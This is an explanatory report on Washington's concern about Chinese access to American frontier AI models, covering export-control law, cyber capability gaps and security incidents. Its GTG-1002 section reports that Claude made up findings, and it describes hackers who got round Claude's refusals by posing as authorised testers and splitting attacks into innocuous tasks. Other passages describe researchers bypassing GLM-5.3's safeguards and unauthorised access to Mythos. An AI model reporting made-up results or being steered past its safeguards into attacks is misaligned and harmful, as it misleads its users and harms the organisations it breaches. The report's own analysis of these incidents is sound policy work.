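# Washington's concern about Chinese access to frontier AI models and its effect on US AI policy

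## What access to a frontier model means and what US law can restrict

Since about 2023, US officials and members of Congress have worried that China could use, imitate, steal or download American frontier artificial intelligence (AI) models to help its armed forces, spies and industry. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 they include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. The worry has led to hearings, bills, rules on computer chips and, in June 2026, a government order after which Anthropic withdrew its two newest models from all customers worldwide.

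People in this debate use "access" to mean very different things. A student in Beijing who types questions into a chatbot has access to a model, and so does an intelligence service that has copied the model onto its own computers. A measure that blocks the student from using the chatbot may do nothing to stop an intelligence service from copying the model.

### Models, weights and answers

A frontier model is a very large calculation. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and predicts the next fragment of text. Thousands of these predictions in a row make an answer, a computer program or a plan. The numbers the model multiplies by, called weights, are set during training rather than chosen by engineers. Computers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights slightly after each error. Later rounds of training with human ratings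 and worked problems turn the text predictor into an assistant.

Training a model produces a file of numbers called weights. The file for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, holds 2.8 trillion of them, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of how export controls affect countries without frontier developers of their own. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run a private copy of the model, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

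Most people have only hosted access, meaning that they use the model through an app or a programming interface while it stays on its developer's or a cloud company's computers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that these users send prompts and receive replies over the internet but do not see the weights, the architecture or the source code. The developer can log their exchanges, refuse their requests or close their accounts. It cannot do this to someone who runs their own copy of the weights. The filters and monitoring that make up part of a model's safeguards run on the developer's servers and are not included with the weights, and whoever holds the weights can retrain the model to weaken its trained refusals.

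Collecting answers in bulk gives a third result, a large amount of text that is good material for training a model but is not itself a model.

### Four kinds of access

Hosted use is the most common kind of access and the easiest to end. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent to attack roughly thirty organisations. A developer that finds such a customer can close the account the same day, but it cannot take back the answers already given or reverse the break-ins already done.

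Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, usually begins as hosted use, but Washington worries about the competing model it can later produce. Harvard Law Review notes that Anthropic has repeatedly accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting its models' abilities by systematically querying them. Anthropic can cut off further queries, but the collector keeps the answers already gathered and any model trained on them. Distillation is also an ordinary technique that developers routinely apply to their own models. The dispute concerns unauthorised distillation, which breaks the source company's terms or access limits.

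Thieves can take a model's weights or the methods used to build it, such as training code, data recipes and research results. If an employee copied the weights and sold them to a laboratory in Shanghai, the laboratory would have a working model, and revoking the employee's password afterwards would not change that. Newer models would overtake the stolen one, but stolen methods may help a rival build its next few models.

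Downloading published weights involves no breach. Some developers release open-weight models, whose files anyone may download. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, American companies such as Meta pioneered the practice, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead it. A Chinese university that runs one of Meta's published models is using files Meta released to the public. Meta can decline to publish its next model, but it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

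### Chips are a different kind of access

Much of what Washington has done about Chinese AI concerns the specialised processors on which companies train and run models, rather than any of these four. A Chinese company that buys a thousand advanced American chips can use them to train its own model or run whatever weights it already has, but the purchase does not give it an American model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls on civilian technology, has restricted such chips since October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes the aim as limiting the computing power that companies headquartered in China can obtain to develop and deploy frontier models. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*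 (2026) eased the policy in January 2026 by replacing a presumption that the bureau would refuse certain chip exports to China with a case-by-case review.

The phrase "remote access" causes confusion because it can mean either renting American chips or using an American model over the internet. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips in data centres outside China. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence" for AI because an executive order changed the official term.) It requires a licence when someone ships advanced chips knowing that they are bound for a data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster put the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing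 performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. The rule covers a Chinese engineer who rents those chips to train a model, but not one who asks Claude or ChatGPT to write code.

The two kinds of control still affect each other. Stolen or downloaded weights need chips to run on, and a company that is short of chips has more reason to save computing power by learning from someone else's model.

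### Who acts in Washington

The Commerce Department, through BIS, writes export rules and grants or refuses licences. It does not always decide alone. BIS (2026) said that the November chip rule was written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, and at their direction. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president and helps to set the administration's position on AI. The security agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, gather intelligence on foreign theft and misuse, investigate it and warn companies about it. In Congress, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party holds hearings, publishes investigations and presses for tighter controls. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the chip rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a step that would "help protect America's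 lead in the AI race". The leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, decide who gets an account and whether to publish weights. They compete with Chinese companies, and some of them give evidence about those competitors.

### The vocabulary of export control

The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, gives the executive branch authority over exports of sensitive items, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which use "item" to mean commodities, software and technology. Technology here means information, roughly the know-how needed to develop, produce or use a controlled product. A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. Whether an exporter needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it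 and what they will do with it.

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, an export includes shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Under this rule, a California laboratory that shows controlled chip designs to a visiting Chinese researcher has exported them to China.

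Under § 772.1 of the BIS regulations, an individual is a "foreign person" if they are not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual under immigration law. The regulations treat "foreign national" as a synonym. Protected individuals include refugees and people with political asylum, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The term therefore covers a British engineer on a work visa but not a Chinese citizen with a green card. Some press reports in June 2026 described it more broadly, as "anyone who is not a US citizen".

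Among organisations, the definition of a foreign person covers foreign governments, international bodies and any company not incorporated in the United States or organised to do business there. Under that wording, a Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary is not a foreign person, though a Chinese employee there on a work visa is. The November chip rule closes this gap for computing power because it depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

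BIS has two further tools for targeting particular companies. One is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. In October 2023, BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, thirteen entities in all, which meant that foundries needed BIS's permission to ship the chips these companies had ordered, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

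In an is-informed letter, BIS tells one exporter that a named item now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new rule would normally go through. These letters are confidential. Just Security reports that Commerce has used them fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often before a broader public rule. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) mentions that Nvidia received such letters about its China sales as recently as 2025. The June 2026 order to Anthropic took the same form, but it named two models and covered foreign persons everywhere.

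### Why hosted models fit the law badly

Congress and BIS built this system for machines, software and technical documents. Each of these has a location and at some point passes from one person to another, so BIS can license the transfer. Weights fit the system fairly well, since sending the file abroad is much like sending a blueprint; Rozenshtein calls them "the cleanest fit". But a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users of a hosted model, because the file never leaves the developer's servers. It would apply to the developer's own foreign researchers. It would also add little protection against theft, since someone stealing the weights would not seek a licence.

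Published weights are hard to restrict for a different reason. The regulations exempt software that its makers have already distributed widely, and open-weight models clearly qualify. In January 2025, BIS issued a rule that added some weights to its control list, but the rule covered only closed models. BIS never enforced it and removed the entry in November 2026.

Export controls fit hosted access worst, partly because of BIS's own past opinions. In 2009 the bureau advised that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of what its customers produce with it. A 2011 opinion said cloud providers did not need deemed-export licences for foreign technical staff who could reach customers' controlled data, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014)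 concluded that a foreign user who sends data to software on an American server and gets processed data back, without downloading the software, has not received an export of software. Users of a hosted model likewise send data to a server and get processed data back.

One counterargument for Commerce is that a determined user can distil a model through its answers, so access amounts to release of the technology. Harvard Law Review finds this weak, because the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a chatbot a release.

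A better argument treats the model's answers as the export. The 2014 opinion left room for this by acknowledging that "there may be export of technology in this context". An answer explaining how to build a controlled cyber weapon could be information necessary to develop a controlled item, and the user has plainly received it. As Rozenshtein sees it, the theory covers dangerous answers, but using it to ban all foreign use requires showing that the developer's filters cannot block those answers, which is a question of fact rather than legal definition.

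Congress has considered settling the matter by statute. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would let BIS require a license for a foreign person's use over a network of an item under US export jurisdiction, if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Its sponsors talked mostly about rented chips, but the text also covers software and technology, so BIS could plausibly apply it to hosted models. The bill had not become law by late June, when the advocacy group FDD Action was urging its passage in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

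The November chip rule avoids the problem by applying its licence requirement to the chips, which someone has to ship to a data centre in Malaysia or Brazil before anyone in China can rent them. There is no such shipment when a model in Virginia answers a question from Shenzhen, because only the answer leaves the United States.

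## Why Washington thinks Chinese access would matter

The case for keeping American models away from China depends on four claims:

1. Frontier models give whoever uses them a real military, cyber or economic advantage.
2. Chinese developers trail American ones, and would trail further without American models to use, imitate, steal or download.
3. The United States can close off those kinds of access at an acceptable cost.
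4. The United States can do something useful with the time it gains.

All four have to hold. For example, even if AI-assisted hacking were very dangerous, a ban would achieve little if Chinese hackers already had a good enough model. Whether the United States can close off access without unacceptable downsides depends on the kind of access, because guarding model weights, screening customers and not publishing a model differ in their downsides and their chances of working.

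### What advantage a frontier model gives

The best evidence of an advantage comes from hacking, because researchers can build a test network and measure how far a model gets into it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that in eighteen months the best public models went from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which the company said had found critical vulnerabilities on its own in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave the model only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic research post, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities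 in critical software.

The military evidence is weaker. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which argues for sanctions on Chinese laboratories, reports that the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute, has documented dozens of Chinese army contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The contracts show that the army wants such systems, but not how much they improve its performance or, since DeepSeek's models are Chinese, what an American model would add. *Red Lines* (2026), a think-tank report on Chinese AI, calls Chinese systems "a serious and growing threat" and counts at least seven developers with strong models, but China already has those models, so the report doesn't show what access to American ones would add either.

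Just Security argues that American laboratories spend billions of dollars on training and recover the money through subscriptions and usage fees, which are harder to charge when a Chinese laboratory copies a model's abilities and gives the result away.

Woodward and Rogoyski give the strongest reason to doubt the cyber advantage. The attacks they review exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. They conclude that AI lets attackers exploit these on a larger scale but does not yet get them into well-secured systems. If so, ordinary security work would do more good than keeping models from China.

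But many organisations have poor security, and when an attack costs £65, it is worthwhile to try many of them. The objection also relies on an analysis from November 2025, before Mythos Preview. Installing every patch protects against flaws already found and fixed, but offers little protection against a model that can find new ones. The claim of an advantage is therefore well supported for hacking and much less so for war or the wider economy.

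### Measuring the capability gap

The capability gap is how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. Researchers measure it in months or in test scores. The gap in months is the time from when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score to the Chinese model's release. The gap in scores is the difference between the two countries' best models on the same day.

The lead can grow by one of these measures and not by another. Suppose the best American score rises by two points a month and Chinese models follow the same path seven months later, which puts them 14 points behind. If both countries' progress later speeds up to four points a month with the same delay, the lead doubles to 28 points but is still seven months.

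A point also means different things on different tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combines results from many tests into one scale. On that scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If an American model has an even chance of solving a task, a Chinese model 400 points lower has odds of one to ten, or about a 9% chance.

A single release can shift the gap between US and Chinese models by months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber tests. A Chinese developer that had kept pace with the trend would have fallen well behind when the model was announced.

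Just Security cites a common estimate that the overall gap has averaged about seven months since 2023. In July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the lead at six to nine months. Seth (2026) reported his estimate and Anthropic's call for tighter export controls in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies those controls would hold back, though its estimate is close to the others.

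How far a Chinese model trails US models depends on the subject tested. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI found that it performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a gap of six months. On hacking, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a gap of four months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the lag also varies between hacking tasks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best models released four months earlier. On a long attack across a simulated network, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

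The newest figure comes from Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which puts Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so their figures do not show whether the gap widened between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Both compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than China with the United States, but the leading open-weight models in these rankings are Chinese.

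### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, before the company published its weights. They used two main tests (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model has to turn each one into a working attack, called an exploit. It might begin by making the faulty code crash, then read and change memory it shouldn't be able to access, then take control of which instructions the program runs next. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. It didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20.

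The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven.

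But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a one-in-ten chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 65% of the time, close to the strongest American model's success rate on a single attempt. Repeated attempts can also be cheap. AISI estimated that a full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A real security team might notice the failed attempts, but the test network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a path through it.

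AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. That is the right comparison for someone who has stolen the weights and can remove the safeguards, but it overstates the American models' advantage for a hacker with an ordinary hosted account, who would face refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Its overall cyber score is less certain than the other models' because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

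Two months later, Anthropic published tests in which Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had been able to do five months earlier. Reporters Baptista and Chen wrote that Zhipu had initially withheld the weights and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Anthropic's researchers still got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

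A joint report by the Select Committee and the House Homeland Security Committee described the two models as comparable at building exploits. The chairmen wrote that the United States could no longer assume it had a safe six-month lead in areas such as cybersecurity. But a five-month gap is not much shorter than six months, or than the seven-month average since 2023. The bigger change is in how dangerous a model can be by the time China catches up with it. A seven-month gap mattered less when the model China caught up with could barely begin an attack on a company network.

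Other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview but did not fully match it. Abdullahi (2026) used the more cautious "nears" in the title *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. CAISI had assessed GLM-5.3 by 17 September, so Barry's estimate implies that the closed models GLM-5.3 matched dated from March at the latest, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Zhipu's own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported, compare GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but much worse at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0%).

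Anthropic has a commercial interest in how officials see Zhipu, but outside testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular reached a similar view after the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once.

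### Would China trail further without American models?

Chhabra said the United States could have been "a year to 18 months ahead" if Chinese companies had not distilled American models. That would be roughly double the present lead. Tests can show that Chinese developers trail, but they can't confirm the estimate, because that would require knowing how Chinese models would have turned out without American answers in their training data. It also comes from a company asking for protection against distillation.

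Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified to the Select Committee in April, gave distillation a smaller role. Chan called the campaigns serious but said that copying outputs can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese laboratories had made real advances of their own. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way to reduce the computing and memory a model needs to process text, and Zhipu adopted it. In Chan's view, Chinese developers trail mainly because they have fewer chips and less money. A Federal Reserve analysis cited in Just Security put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%. Chan said Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

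Advocates of tighter controls can accept all of this, since a shortage of chips also gives Chinese developers more reason to learn from American models. Chan, too, lists distillation among the likely reasons Chinese developers have stayed close, along with efficient engineering, smuggled chips and rented computing power abroad. It is therefore plausible that China would trail further without American models, but how much further is uncertain.

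### What a lead is worth

AISI describes the gap as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Project Glasswing was an attempt to do this, but Woodward and Rogoyski suggest the immediate problem may be that AI systems find flaws faster than organisations can repair them.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models mathematically when delay helps. A laboratory must decide whether to restrict an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, or release its weights. If it restricts the model, a well-resourced attacker such as a state agency will eventually get an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that the chance of this happening in any short period stays constant. If the rate is $\lambda_S$ per year, the attacker waits $1/\lambda_S$ years on average.

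The attacker may have several routes to a substitute, including theft, distillation, access through intermediaries and another developer's release. The rates for these routes add up, so if each of four routes yielded a substitute at a rate of 0.25 a year, the average wait would be one year. Completely closing one route would extend the wait to only sixteen months.

Defenders who get the model early also need time to use it. If they finish at a rate of $\mu$ per year, and the laboratory never releases the weights, their chance of finishing before the attacker gets a substitute is:

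$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}$$

This equals the attacker's average wait divided by the sum of that wait and the defenders' average repair time. If the attacker waits seven months and repairs take a year, the defenders' chance is 7/19, or 37%. Extending the lead to ten months raises it to 45%. Cutting the repair time to six months while leaving the lead at seven raises it to 54%. With these numbers, faster repairs are worth more than three extra months of lead. (Treating the capability gap as the attacker's average wait is a simplification, since a Chinese agency might steal a model sooner or find an older one good enough.)

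The formula supports the view that a short lead helps defenders little when repairs are slow. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average to finish and attackers take three months. A one-year head start then gives the defenders an 11% chance of finishing first, and an unlimited head start would barely raise that chance.

Delay can still reduce harm by giving attackers less time with the capability. Commey's baseline discounts future harm at a rate of 0.35 a year. In the simplest version of the model, an average wait of seven months avoids about 17% of the harm that a state attacker would do if it had the capability from the start, and an average wait of eighteen months avoids about 34%. Restriction can also stop less skilled attackers, who may have no other way to get a comparable model.

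Those savings have to outweigh what everyone else loses. Small companies and volunteer software maintainers may have fewer ways to find a substitute than a foreign intelligence service does, in which case restriction delays the defenders longer than the attacker. If defenders have good alternatives and the attacker has few, restriction delays the attacker longer. In one such case, Commey calculates that releasing the model would add about 3.7 times as much capability to the attacker as to the defenders after a year. If a state already has an adequate substitute, restricting the model doesn't reduce that state's capability, though it may still keep the model from criminals.

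Commey ran the full model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by release in 31.3%, and permanent restriction in 18.3%. Release with minimal restrictions was best in the rest. Commey chose the ranges for the assumptions as illustrations, so these shares are not probabilities. Narrower ranges cut the share for permanent restriction to 7.7%, and wider ones raised it to 32.3%.

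Washington also faces a different choice from the laboratory in Commey's model. A rule that excludes only Chinese users would let American defenders keep using the hosted model, so it would hamper them less than withholding the model from the public would. The value of the lead would still depend on how quickly they made repairs and whether China had another model good enough for the task.

### Adoption and self-reliance

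Another objection is that the country with the best model may not benefit most from AI. A factory that uses an adequate model every day may gain more than one that has yet to adopt a better model. Chan argued that Chinese policymakers care less about building the most capable system than about using AI in factories, hospitals, research and government. Chinese companies offer inexpensive models that developers can adapt, and these have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models.

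This argument is persuasive for many commercial uses but applies less well to hacking, where a small improvement can turn a browser crash into control of the machine. In the testimony, Chan still supported keeping an American edge in frontier models and restricting technology that helps China's armed forces, while doing more to strengthen AI development at home.

Chan also warned that controls can push China towards self-reliance. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. By 2025 Chinese chips made up 41% of that market, about half of them from Huawei. Chan said American restrictions had slowed Chinese AI in the short term but might speed up Chinese chipmaking over the longer term. Controls that gain the US a lead now could therefore make later controls less effective.

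China wanted its own chip industry long before these restrictions, as Chan acknowledged. In 2014 it set a goal of becoming a global leader in every major part of the industry by 2030. Its factories still struggle to make advanced chips in large numbers without the best foreign equipment. Chips are an imperfect guide to what would happen with models, because Chinese companies already build their own models and have less foreign technology to replace.

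## Chinese use of American hosted models

Chinese users of a hosted model send tasks to an American company's computers, so the company can cut them off if it knows who they are. These users vary widely, but the debate in Washington often treats them as one group.

Ordinary people in China use American chatbots much as people elsewhere do. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their products there, but some people use them through virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a connection through a server in another country, RTÉ reported. Chinese companies have more money and more to gain, since some build competing models. Their foreign subsidiaries can open accounts from countries where the American companies do business. State hackers lie about who they are and use the models to break into computers. Blocking Chinese internet addresses will stop many ordinary people but few state hackers, who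 can do far more harm.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-documented case of hostile use is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

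The operators built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run software as well as write it. The program split each attack into small tasks, assigned them to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. Claude mostly used freely available security tools. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the operators posed as security professionals doing authorised tests and gave it tasks that looked harmless on their own.

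A human operator began each attack by entering a target. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit one. The operator reviewed the findings and approved the break-in. Claude then collected passwords, tested where they worked, searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to an intelligence service. The operator approved what to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimated that the operator made perhaps four to six important decisions per attack.

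Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The estimate seems to leave out the work of building the program. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people did that work and called it the hardest part. He thought the same attacks would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. So the campaign is stronger evidence that AI extends what skilled hackers can do than that it lets unskilled people carry out similar attacks.

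Claude also invented results. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check all its claims. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, according to testimony by Logan Graham, head of its Frontier Red Team, in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The company then spent ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts as it found them. Some accounts could therefore have stayed open for about three weeks. That was long enough for the operators to hand their access to other teams, and Anthropic found signs that they did.

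### Doubts about the campaign

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attribution to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its published report contains no evidence for this. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets fitted the goals of China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. He said the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He also said Anthropic had further evidence it could not disclose.

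Anthropic's attribution of the hacking to the Chinese state is plausible, but the public has to rely on Anthropic's account. The hackers' office hours would fit anyone in China's time zone, and a careful impostor could observe Chinese holidays. The overlap with earlier groups is better evidence, but outsiders cannot check it. China's Foreign Ministry said Anthropic had made the accusation without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

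Security researchers also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' tools and the addresses of their computers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations use these to find out whether the same group has attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, said the techniques were all off the shelf and that existing defences could detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies and research laboratories. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done.

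Others doubted that the campaign mattered much. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asked why attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Ars Technica also pointed to the low success rate and asked whether people using older methods would have done better. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a senator alarmed by the report that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", as The Stack reported. Meta was publishing its models' weights at the time and stood to lose from strict regulation.

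The success rate is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations a human team would have breached in the same time. If one operator can do the work of ten people, failures matter little. But the doubts about novelty are fair, because the attackers used old tools against ordinary weaknesses and Anthropic has not published enough for anyone else to measure how much Claude helped.

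A simple explanation for Chinese state hackers' use of Claude is that it was better at the work, since open-weight models were then well behind the best closed ones in AISI's hacking tests. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the choice odd because the hackers could have used a private model without an American company watching, and she suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. Her suggestion is hard to reconcile with Graham's testimony that the group invested heavily in avoiding detection.

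If so, the advantage of using an American model will shrink once Chinese models are good enough for hackers' needs. Monitoring would still be valuable. Because the attackers were using Anthropic's computers, the company could see this campaign, warn the victims and improve its detection. It could not have seen the campaign if the same group had run a downloaded model on its own machines.

### Blocking countries and owners

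The simplest restriction is to refuse service in a country. Anthropic's terms of service prohibit use in China, and ChatGPT is unavailable there too. A company can check where a connection comes from or where a payment card was issued, but users can get around these checks with a VPN and a card issued outside China.

A country block also does not cover a Chinese company's offices in other countries. Anthropic said in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) that Chinese companies were gaining access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Its new rule bars any organisation controlled through ownership from a place where Anthropic does not offer its products, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. If a Shanghai company owns all of a Cayman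 Islands holding company that owns 60% of a Dublin firm, the Dublin firm cannot use Claude.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rule. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Subsidiaries could also use Claude to build products for China's armed forces, or use its answers to train competing models. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the rule as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. OpenAI's products were already unavailable there, but the ownership test was new. The rule costs Anthropic some revenue, but it also keeps competitors from using Claude.

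An ownership test works on companies that have registered owners and would face consequences for lying about them. It did not stop GTG-1002, a hacking group that Anthropic detected less than two weeks after announcing its ownership rule. The hackers posed as a security firm and would not have disclosed any control by a Chinese ministry.

Identity checks could make such lies harder by tying an account to a real person or company, although a front company with genuine papers would still pass. They suit products with few customers, each of whom has a good reason to put up with paperwork. Checking the passports of everyone who uses a chatbot would shut out people without suitable documents and require the developer to store a lot of sensitive data.

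### The limited release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic was stricter with Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, and gave access only to organisations it had chosen. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners used the model through Anthropic's API or three cloud services, so it remained a hosted model.

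Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed source, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

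One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group guessed where Anthropic had put the model, partly from information about the company's earlier practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The source said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond them or affected its own core systems.

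None of these reports linked the group to China, but David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if "some random Discord online forum" could get in, China already had. Lindner was guessing, on the grounds that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access and a spy needs only one of them. In June, an unnamed source said the White House suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). The source did not say which group it was or how it had gained access, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about that month's export controls.

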